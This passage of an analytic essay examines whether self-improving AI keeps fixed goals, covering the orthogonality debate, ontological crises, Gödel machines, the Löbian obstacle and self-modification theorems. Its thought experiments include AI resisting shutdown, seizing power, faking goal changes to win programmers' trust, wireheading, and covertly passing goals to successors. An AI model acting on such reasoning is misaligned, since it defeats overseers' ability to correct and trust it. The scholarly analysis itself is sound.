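Training successors from scratch doesn't rule out a lasting goal either. A model that writes training data, grades answers and helps to evaluate its successor has several chances to influence what that successor pursues. If it used them to pass on its own goal, and the evaluators didn't notice, that goal would survive from one generation to the next while the laboratory kept improving its technology.

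## Can a mind general enough to redesign itself keep a goal it never questions?

A model can pass its goal on to its successors only if it still has that goal when it helps to train them. Omohundro's argument makes keeping the goal look easy, because a chess engine that rewrites its search routine has no reason to stop pursuing chess points. But a chess engine can't consider anything except chess. A machine that can do AI research probably also understands economics, history and what people think about right and wrong. Such a machine seems less likely to redesign every part of itself without ever asking whether its goal is worth pursuing.

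Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turned this doubt into an objection to the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it. (They call this the singularity claim and trace it to Good.)
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
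3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest. The second is about instrumental intelligence, as Bostrom himself explains. If Müller and Cannon are right, the argument is invalid. This is a charge of equivocation rather than category error, because each premise makes sense and may well be true.

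Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that part, and the rest of the machine's intelligence might still affect its goals.

Müller and Cannon lay out the possibilities in a two-by-two table. Instrumental intelligence is consistent with the orthogonality thesis but perhaps not with existential risk, and the reverse is true of general intelligence. They put a question mark after each "inconsistent", and their objection depends on whether those two inconsistencies are real.

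The objection doesn't affect the forecast that AI technology will improve recursively. It threatens the claim that a self-improving agent will keep its goal.

### Stepping outside the chessboard

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. Suppose first that both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. A machine that outperforms people in virtually every domain should also be able to reflect on its goals and change them.

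Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo already plays Go better than any person, and it threatens nobody. A chess program has no information about the world outside the board, not even what the pieces look like. To become dangerous, it would have to work out, like the chess computer in one of Omohundro's thought experiments, that it could win more games with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and protection from being switched off.

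Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider "frame", meaning the range of things a system treats as relevant to its task. An adult playing chess with a small child changes frames when she decides the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and lets the child win. They also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

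Their key question is why a machine that can widen its frame this far would stop before it questioned its goal. To make the line look arbitrary, they imagine a vastly improved Go program called AlphaGo+++. On the usual picture, some thoughts are accessible to it:

- It could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose.
- It can't win if somebody turns it off.
- Dominating the world would improve its chances, and so would killing everyone.

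Other thoughts are supposed to be inaccessible:

- Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate people's rights.
- Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.
- Some things are more important than winning at Go.

A self-improving machine has to widen its frame, because it has to treat its own code as something in the world that it can change. So if a wide enough frame leads a mind to question its goal, the objection applies to self-improving machines in particular.

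But the general is an awkward example for Müller and Cannon. She gives up the battle to win the war, so she revises one goal to serve another that she keeps. She never asks whether the war is worth winning. The machine in Omohundro's thought experiment widens its frame in the same way, but it values everything new it considers only as a means of winning at chess.

### A goal as its own judge

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He goes through four explanations that Müller and Cannon had considered for why a superintelligence might keep a bad goal:

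1. It can't reflect on its goals. Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever people can.
2. It can reflect on them but doesn't. He thinks it would do so sometimes, and leaves open how often.
3. It reflects on them but doesn't revise them. This is his own answer, apart from some special cases.
4. It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones. He rejects this too, because a machine's goal is whatever it acts towards.

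His reason for the third answer is the same reason a chess engine wouldn't change its goal to playing draughts. Suppose a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. However carefully it reflects, it has only its current goal to judge by, so it compares the two by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching to ecosystems would almost certainly lead to fewer, so it doesn't switch.

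The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some deeper standard, and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that".

On this answer, a paperclip maximiser by definition never gives up paperclips for something worthier, but the definition doesn't show how many of the machines people build will be such maximisers. Müller and Cannon could accept the definition and restate their doubt as a prediction that no machine general enough to redesign itself will fit it.

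The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) doubt that reason requires an agent to keep its goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they distinguish means-rationality, choosing suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Proponents of the standard argument rely only on means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent never violates means-rationality by dropping a goal, because by the time the agent fails to achieve the goal, it no longer has that goal.

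A critic in the LessWrong thread *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and leave the wall unfinished. She knows this but doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and doesn't paint on the second, but by then she no longer has the goal. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing not to get one.

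The critic seems right about a fixed-goal optimiser, since pressing the button scores higher on its present objective. In the same thread, Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually rational and says the paper claims only that dropping one isn't irrational. The paper doesn't predict what any AI will do.

Still, the example shows that pursuing a goal is different from protecting it. A machine might judge the future by its current goal or by whatever goal it will have at the time, and only the first kind of machine has a clear reason to press the button. Which standard a machine uses depends on its design, and formal models of self-modifying agents give different results for the two designs.

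Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's also need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If Marian's neighbour will finish the wall whatever she does, it isn't obvious that keeping her goal promotes anything.

### What a Go program could think

Häggström answers the AlphaGo+++ list by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider everything on both lists, since people can, but it wouldn't have to accept everything it considered. People can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and the more intelligent they are, the less likely they are to believe it.

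One of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won by the program, this is false, and a program that understood its goal would see that. If "utility" means something else, such as pleasure minus suffering, the program could agree without changing its behavior, because it isn't trying to increase that kind of utility.

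Some of the other thoughts would be useful to a program planning to dominate the world. It needs to know that people will suffer and regard their rights as violated, since that affects how hard they will resist. It also has a reason to prefer consistent goals, because a machine with inconsistent ones may undo its own work. So the line between the two lists isn't as arbitrary as Müller and Cannon suggest. The program lacks a reason to act on certain thoughts, and it can still lack one however wide its frame becomes.

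Häggström also suggests that we change our goals so often because we don't know what our final goals are, or whether we have any. A paperclip maximiser would know exactly what its final goal was. The nearest human equivalent he can think of is an addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

People may have no final goals, but if so, they can't show that a general intelligence is able to have one, and they were the only clear example of general intelligence we had before AI. Häggström has explained why human reflection needn't carry over to machines, but he still needs evidence that a mind as broad as ours can be organised around a single number.

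### Giving up a goal to serve it

Häggström does think that a machine would change its final goal in some situations. In one of his examples, a far more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its source code. It orders the maximiser to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. (Häggström notes that this may fail if the machine follows functional decision theory, a newer and disputed theory of rational choice intended partly to make agents resistant to blackmail.)

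Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, had already described gentler versions of this. Suppose a machine would make a million paperclips if left running, but its programmers don't trust it and there is a 90% chance that they will switch it off. It can expect to make 100,000. It could promise to look after the programmers' interests, but they know that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was powerful. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. If this halves its output but cuts the chance of a shutdown to 10%, it can now expect to make 450,000 paperclips, so the rewrite serves its original goal.

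If the machine could fake the change, it would expect 900,000 and have no reason to make it for real. Miller and colleagues therefore say that other agents must be able to observe its goal at least partly. The machine must also have something to gain or lose from how those agents treat it.

Miller and colleagues describe three environments. A machine far more powerful than everyone around it has no need to change its goal. One that faces a few powerful agents would probably modify its goal to some extent. In fierce competition with many equals, a machine would give up nearly all of its original goal, since any machine that refused would fall behind and might not survive. They treat the last two cases as exceptions to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, under which almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They don't dispute a weaker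 form, which requires only that some suitable environment exists for each combination.

This makes the speed of self-improvement important. A machine that became the most powerful agent almost overnight would skip the period in which it needed others' trust, and its goal would probably survive. If it instead improved over many years among rivals and regulators, it might repeatedly have to trade away part of its goal.

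In each of these cases, the machine gives up its goal for the sake of paperclips, not because it decides they aren't worth making. This isn't the kind of change Müller and Cannon had in mind, but it means we can't assume a machine will keep its original goal just because it judges everything by that goal.

### Would moral knowledge change the goal?

Häggström admits that his reply could fail if there are objective truths about right and wrong, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out.

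If all of the Tall Order holds, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would presumably give up paperclips, unless morality favoured making them. Häggström concedes that in that case his answer to Lindenfors was somewhat circular, because he assumed that a machine can have a stable final goal of any kind, which is part of what he was defending. The Tall Order wouldn't necessarily save humanity. If the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

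Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Analysis, 2024) that even this concession is too generous. The last part of the Tall Order is a version of moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right has some motivation to do it. Dung tests the view on amoralists, people who understand morality well enough to teach it but feel no pull to act on it. Internalists don't deny that such people exist, but they say that an amoralist who calls killing wrong isn't making a genuine moral judgement. They could say the same of a machine that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but that wouldn't make the machine any less dangerous.

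In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of the specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If Dung is right, these views matter less than they seem to. To rely on the Tall Order, an internalist would have to show that a superintelligence must be capable of moral judgement in the full sense, including motivation, which is more or less what the argument was supposed to establish.

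Dung answers Müller and Cannon similarly, arguing that the orthogonality thesis is about how intelligence relates to goals, not to moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any person and still have no motive to follow them. To the objection that people revise their final goals, Dung replies that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise, or that people and machines may differ in this respect.

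The first suggestion seems doubtful to me as a general account, since people have starved themselves for a cause. The second is more plausible, and Dung supports it with evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward that someone else has specified. Engineers can use the same methods for a very wide range of rewards, including pointless ones. One video game system learned to collect points by going round in circles. A system can therefore become very skilled while pursuing something no reflective player would care about.

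Dung leaves open whether this carries over to the much wider abilities of a superintelligence. Perhaps a system can learn those abilities only under certain rewards, which would limit the goals a superintelligence could have. The philosopher Peter Railton makes a related suggestion, based partly on research on psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Dung says that to refute the orthogonality thesis, critics would have to show that some ability requires particular final goals. David Deutsch makes roughly this kind of claim about creativity.

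### Goals as guesses

Deutsch's case against a permanent goal doesn't depend on moral truth. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, follows the philosopher Karl Popper, whose theory of knowledge goes by the name of critical rationalism. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising the guesses.
2. Nobody can specify in advance what a successful explanation will look like, so this search has no predetermined objective.
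3. "Objectives are ideas like any others", and a thinker improves them as part of the search.
4. A mind that can't criticise some of its ideas has lost access to part of the search, and will do worse when it meets an unforeseen problem.

On this view, chess engines are the wrong model for general intelligence. Deutsch says every improvement in them since Turing's 1948 design came from restricting the program more tightly to moves likely to lead to a win. A general intelligence could choose the most interesting move instead of the winning one, refuse to play, or invent another game. He thinks making one that couldn't help playing chess would be immoral, like raising a child who could never choose a different life. Some of his followers add that any attempt to build a permanent goal into a general mind will fail for technical reasons.

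If step 4 is right, a fixed-goal optimiser would be bad at the kind of research that recursive self-improvement needs. Deutsch's evidence is that people capable of creativity invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years, which he attributes to cultures that raised children to dread anything new. But as he describes them, those cultures suppressed new tools and stories as well as new values, so we can't infer from them what would happen to a mind that was free to criticise everything except one final aim.

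Proponents can reply that designing better machines requires criticizing subgoals, which a machine can do while its final goal stays fixed. Suppose the chess engine starts with the subgoal of examining more positions per second. It then finds that it wins more often by examining fewer positions and judging them better, so it drops that subgoal. Later it might discard its whole way of describing a position, or its procedure for finding improvements. Each time, it can decide whether to make the change by counting chess points.

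The hyperagent experiments fit this reply fairly well, since the improvers changed while the scoring stayed the same. The agents in *The Red Queen hypothesis*, however, stalled when their test never changed, as Deutsch would expect. But a test is only a stand-in for what its designers want. Replacing a test that has stopped being useful also revises a subgoal, which a machine could do without changing its final goal.

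Deutsch's argument is stronger when the final goal doesn't specify how to measure success. A machine told to win at chess can check whether it has won, but one told to understand the universe has to work out what would count as understanding, and its answer may change as it learns. It could keep the same wording for its goal and still end up pursuing something its designers wouldn't recognise. I don't think this shows that every general mind has to question its goal, but it does show that the line between a goal and a subgoal depends on how precisely somebody has specified the goal.

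### When the goal's terms disappear

Even a precise goal can become unclear if the machine improves its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model, or ontology. A better model may not contain those things. In de Blanc's example, a machine that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and have no clear boundaries. The machine has to work out what its goal means in the new model before it can plan anything.

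This case is harder for Häggström than the question Lindenfors put to him. Häggström's machine keeps its goal because it judges every proposed change by that goal. But if the goal has no meaning in the new model, the machine can't use the goal to judge how to translate it into that model.

De Blanc suggests a method for simple models with a finite number of states. For each state s in the new model, the agent finds the probability P(r | s) that it corresponds to each state r in the old one. It then carries its old utilities over:

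U_new(s) = Σ P(r | s) × U_old(r), summed over all old states r.

To find these probabilities, the agent looks for translations in both directions that let it use either model in place of the other. For example, if it translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction that the new model gives directly. The two models' predictions of the agent's sensor readings should also match as closely as possible.

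He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five places. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search program was approximately this:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
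| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

This translation assigns a utility of 1 to the right-hand end of the new corridor and 0 to everywhere else, as most people would expect.

The result is less tidy if the agent's goal was instead to stand in the second place from the left. By the same table, the second place in the new corridor has a utility of 1 and the middle place has about ½. If something blocked the second place, the agent would now settle for the middle one. Its original goal contained no such preference, because the old model had no middle place. The preference comes from the translation method, and another reasonable method might have given the middle place a utility of 0.

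In more serious cases, nothing in the new model may correspond to the old term. Chemists once believed that burning and rusting both released a substance called phlogiston. Suppose someone in 1750 had built a machine to minimize the release of phlogiston. If the machine then discovered oxygen, its goal wouldn't determine whether it should prevent fires, prevent rust as well, or conclude that it had already succeeded because phlogiston doesn't exist.

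Some goals are less fragile. Chess has formal rules, so what counts as checkmate doesn't depend on physics. An agent can also avoid the problem if its goal refers only to its own inputs, which don't change when its model does. AIXI, for example, pursues only its reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. People who build machines usually care about what happens in the world, and a machine that pursues only a signal may try to tamper with it.

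A machine could also keep its old model for judging outcomes and use the new one only for making predictions, but it would still have to translate those predictions into the old model's terms. Refusing to adopt better models would protect the goal, but, as de Blanc says, an agent with a fixed ontology isn't very powerful.

None of this amounts to questioning a goal in Müller and Cannon's sense, which means considering whether the goal is worth pursuing. The phlogiston machine only has to work out what its goal means. A machine that redesigns itself may therefore have to revise its methods, its subgoals and sometimes its concepts, but there is no good argument yet that it must also reject its final goal. When its concepts change, though, it may have to settle what that goal is, and it may do so in a way its designers don't want.

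De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He suggests that programmers could specify a goal in one model that they understand and have it translated into a family of other models before they switch the machine on. That would help with any model they can describe in advance, but a machine that keeps improving itself may come up with models that nobody has described.

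## Can a formal optimiser with a fixed goal improve itself at all?

A machine changes when it replaces classical physics with quantum physics, or one subgoal with another. The standard mathematical model of a goal-directed agent does not allow such changes, so it seems to leave a fixed-goal optimiser nothing to improve. Critics can base their strongest version of the category-error charge on this.

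*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts with a model that it later alters. As in Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and its environment exchange actions and observations, and the agent is defined as its policy, the rule for what to do after every possible history.

Suppose there are two actions, two possible observations and three turns. The agent can face one history on the first turn (the empty one), four on the second and 16 on the third, or 21 in total. A policy picks one of the two actions for each history, so there are 2^21 policies, or about 2.1 million. The agent follows one of these policies from beginning to end. It may play badly at first and better later without changing its policy, because the policy already covered what to do after a bad start. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is true even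 of standard learning algorithms.

No change of policy could improve Hutter's AIXI on the Legg-Hutter measure, because AIXI already has the highest possible score.

Optimality isn't the main problem, because even a policy that resigns every game of chess on the first move, which is about as bad as a policy can be, can't improve itself. In this model, saying "the agent improves itself" is odd in the same way as saying "the number seven gets bigger", whatever the agent's goal and however well it plays. That looks like a category error, but it comes from representing the agent as a mathematical function. A real chess computer also has a memory that something could overwrite.

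### Putting the agent in the world

In the standard model, an agent's actions affect only its environment. But in an example from Everitt and colleagues, a Mars rover can damage its own computer by driving into a rock. An agent that took the standard model literally would expect to carry on as before after such a crash.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the boundary between agent and environment in two steps. In their 2011 paper, an agent can change its own program through some of its actions. In their 2012 paper, the environment runs the agent's program and can rewrite it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant later illustrated the difference with two characters in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei plays a video game from outside, and nothing in the game can change him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it,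 and she is made of parts she can alter.

A machine inside the world might seem unable to hold even a complete description of itself, since the description would have to contain a description of the description, and so on. But a short instruction shows how to avoid the regress:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

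An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it prints the whole instruction. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that generalises this trick, and Zhang and colleagues use it to construct programs that simulate their own source code. They find no evidence that current language models have this complete access to themselves, so the theorem shows only that such self-knowledge is possible.

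Everitt and colleagues let the agent's actions change its own policy. Each action has two parts, a move and a choice of the policy to use on the next turn. "The agent improves itself" then means that it installs a policy with a higher expected score than the old one. The agent can't choose from every possible policy. Adding an action to select each policy would create still more policies, so some would always lack an action that selects them.

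An agent that starts with the best policy gains nothing by replacing it. For self-improvement to be useful as well as meaningful, the agent must have some limitation, and every real machine has limited computing power.

### A hundred seconds

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made limits on computation part of the definition of a rational agent in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They call a program "bounded optimal" if it gets the best results of any program running on a particular machine in a particular kind of environment. They judge programs rather than individual actions because a machine may need a century to work out which action is best in principle. By their standard, a program that finds good moves quickly can beat one that finds perfect moves too late.

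Suppose a program's goal is to solve as many problems as it can in 100 seconds. Each problem takes it ten seconds. It can spend 40 of those seconds rewriting its method, which would cut the time per problem to four seconds, and another 40 on a second rewrite, which would cut it to two.

| Rewrites | Time left for problems | Cost per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 |
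| 1 | 60 seconds | 4 seconds | 15 |
| 2 | 20 seconds | 2 seconds | 10 |

The solver works at the meta level for 40 seconds, makes one rewrite, and returns to its problems. Its goal never changes, and the first rewrite is an improvement by the standard of that goal, while a second isn't worth the time. This isn't a category error, because an object-level goal can justify both starting the meta-level work and stopping it.

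The stopping point depends on how much time the solver has. With 120 seconds, it solves 20 problems whether it rewrites itself once or twice, and with any more time it solves more by rewriting itself twice. With 1,000 seconds, it would solve 100 problems without rewriting, 240 after one rewrite and 460 after two. So a machine with more time left has more reason to improve itself than one with less, even if they have the same goal.

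Improvements can also run out while there is plenty of time left. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, imagines a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to its own code. It might gain 20% the first time and 3% the second, and would gain nothing after a few more rounds.

The critic can still reply that a program starting with the two-second method would solve 50 problems, so the solver was never the best program for its machine. If it had been, it would have had nothing to improve, just like AIXI. The critic is right, so a fixed-goal optimiser improves itself only to make up for something its designers didn't know or didn't install. But designers always leave something out, and the argument for self-improvement doesn't depend on the machine starting out perfect.

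### Searching for the best improver

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wenyi Wang, 2018) drops the assumption that the solver knows what each rewrite would do, but keeps the fixed standard. It defines a finite set of programs, each able to write other programs, and a fixed score for each program, where lower is better. The current program writes a candidate. If the candidate has a better score, it replaces the current program. Otherwise, the current program tries again.

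In this definition, the score measures how good a program is at leading to better programs, and skill at any other task doesn't count. One program is the target, and every other program's score is the number of attempts the process should need, on average, to get from that program to the target. Wang's example has four programs:

| Current program | Chance of writing A | B | C | D | Expected attempts to reach A |
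|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the target) | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| B | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 1.33 |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.67 |
| D | 0% | 58% | 0% | 42% | 3.06 |

Program C picks at random. Program D can never write the target itself, but it often writes B, which is good at writing A. If the process starts at C, its first candidate might be D, which it rejects, and the next might be B, which it accepts. Once the process reaches A, no candidate can replace A.

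Wang then simulated much larger sets, with up to 2^20 (about a million) programs. The expected number of attempts grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added about the same small number of attempts. This is far faster than trying programs at random. All 100 runs on a set of a million programs reached the target.

Wang acknowledges that the computer worked out all the scores beforehand, which took longer than checking every program to find the best one. The simulated programs were also just lists of random probabilities. The result therefore shows how quickly a system could improve itself if it already had a reliable way to tell better improvers from worse ones. A real system has to estimate which programs are better improvers, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does by scoring whole families of agents.

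### Rewriting only on proof

A system that relies on an estimate may make a rewrite that fails. Suppose the solver's first rewrite might fail, so that it still takes ten seconds per problem. It would then solve only six problems in its remaining 60 seconds. Trying the rewrite still raises its expected total as long as the chance of success is above about 44%.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, rewrites itself only after it proves that making the rewrite now would bring higher expected utility than continuing to search for proofs. The comparison takes account of rewrites it might find later, so the machine won't accept a small improvement that rules out a much larger one. One part of its program deals with the outside world, and another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code and utility function, and what its designers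 know about the environment.

The machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs. Zhang and colleagues note that one kind of theorem therefore covers every level of improvement. A better way of playing chess, learning chess or finding improvements has to pass the same test. The test also covers changes to the goal. Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), cites Schmidhuber's conclusion that the machine can rewrite its utility function only if it first proves that the change is useful according to the current one.

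So there is a precise design for a fixed-goal optimiser that improves itself, at least on paper. In practice, finding proofs takes time. If the solver needs 25 seconds to prove that its first rewrite works, it has 75 seconds left. It should then make the rewrite, because it can solve eight more problems with it and only seven without it. But it would have solved ten if it had never looked for a proof.

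Yampolskiy describes this family of designs as a brute-force search through all possible source code up to some length, and judges it infeasible. There are about 10^30 strings of just 100 bits, or about a dozen typed characters, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Schmidhuber's machine can use cleverer search methods, but Zhang and colleagues prove that no procedure can determine, for every possible rewrite, whether it is an improvement. A machine that requires proof will therefore miss some changes that would have helped.

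### Why an agent can't vouch for its equal

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a more specific problem with proof, which they called the Löbian obstacle. It arises when an agent that acts only on proof wants to build a successor that does the same. The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and can reason about its own proofs. For any statement φ, Löb's theorem says:

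If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

According to the theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. For example, if T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. A sound theory therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

Now suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The agent reasons as follows:

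1. The successor will do something only if it has proved in T that doing it is safe. (The agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.)
2. So if the successor does b, then T proves that b is safe.
3. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
4. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

Löb's theorem rules out step 3 unless the agent can already prove for itself that b is safe. The agent could approve a successor by checking every action the successor might ever take, but then there would be little point in building the successor. People build chess programs because the programs find moves their makers can't predict. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require any useful account of trust to allow for a successor whose particular actions the agent can't foresee. They call this requirement the Vingean principle.

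The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. If its own theory is T plus the axiom that T's proofs are reliable, it can carry out step 3 for a successor that uses plain T. That successor has the same problem and has to build one with a still weaker theory. An agent that starts ten such axioms above T can approve ten generations, but each can prove less than its parent, which is close to the opposite of recursive self-improvement.

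The obstacle doesn't affect rewrites whose results the agent can check directly. If the solver can prove that a new multiplication routine always gives the same answers as the old one in less time, it can install the routine without any general claim about T. The obstacle arises when the new version will make further decisions based on its own proofs, as a system that keeps improving itself would have to.

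### Trust without proof

One response is to change the logic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered theories with an unspecified number that falls by one with each generation. An agent can then trust its successor for the remaining generations without knowing how many there are. But this builds an odd assumption into everything the agent believes, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff didn't consider the problem solved.

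Another response is to stop requiring certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. An agent might be 99.9% confident that T's proofs are reliable without being able to prove it, much as mathematicians trust arithmetic. This response is open to a fixed-goal optimiser, because its definition doesn't require a proof. The solver, for example, needed only a 44% chance that its rewrite would work.

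Escaping the theorem still doesn't show that such an agent will trust its successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note that Armstrong offered no positive result and try to supply one. They say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it over time.

Ordinary expected-utility reasoning doesn't always tile, meaning that an agent using it may have reason to replace it with a different way of making decisions. In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that goes by its current information refuses. If it knows about the game in advance, it has a reason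 to rewrite itself so that it will pay. This would improve how it makes decisions without changing its goal.

Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it received any information. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. They prove that this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, provided that its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. They find the proof unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in advance with one huge calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust.

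A more realistic version makes one decision at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it pressed red before, red has the higher expected payoff, even though pressing green both times would have paid more. To prove that this version tiles, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such failures don't occur, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They describe their results as sketches that are still a long way from offering much practical advice.

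Nobody has a satisfactory general theory of how a reasoning system could justifiably trust a more capable successor. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants guarantees about a self-improving AI, but a machine that doesn't require that justification could still rewrite itself.

### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues leave the question of proof aside and assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do. They find that whether such an agent would keep its utility function, as Omohundro predicted it would, depends on how it values the future.

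Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1. Suppose it has ten games left, expects to score 0.65 in each, and would lose them all after typing the command because it would have no reason to play well.

| Type of agent | Which utility function judges the future | Whose play the agent predicts | Value of typing the command | Value of playing on |
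|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Makes no difference | 10 | 6.5 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its unmodified self | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Realistic | The present one | Its modified self | 0 | 6.5 |

Only the realistic agent reliably refuses to type the command. The hedonistic agent types it, and Everitt and colleagues consider this design the most worrying because, in the worst case, the agent would afterwards aim only to survive and keep receiving perfect scores. The ignorant agent doesn't predict that the command would affect its play, so it has no preference about typing it and may ruin itself by accident.

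Häggström's paperclip maximiser, which judges every new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, is a realistic agent in this sense. A very capable machine doesn't have to work this way. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can produce agents of the other two types if its designers overlook self-modification.

Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. Hibbard had already shown that an optimal agent of this kind has no need to modify itself, but he assumed it would modify itself only for a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

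The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The agent can work out an optimal policy, which in most environments would take far more computing power than any machine has.
- It knows what every available modification would do.
- Its utility function and its beliefs about the world take no account of its modifications as such. This excludes the predictor with the coin, which responds to what kind of agent it faces.
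- Nobody else can modify the agent.

Even under these assumptions, the agent's later policies are exactly as good as the first by the original measure. The theorem is about keeping a goal safe during self-modification. Everitt and colleagues mention that some rewrites could save computing time without changing what the agent does. A machine with limited computing power could benefit from those, but it would not satisfy the theorem's first assumption.

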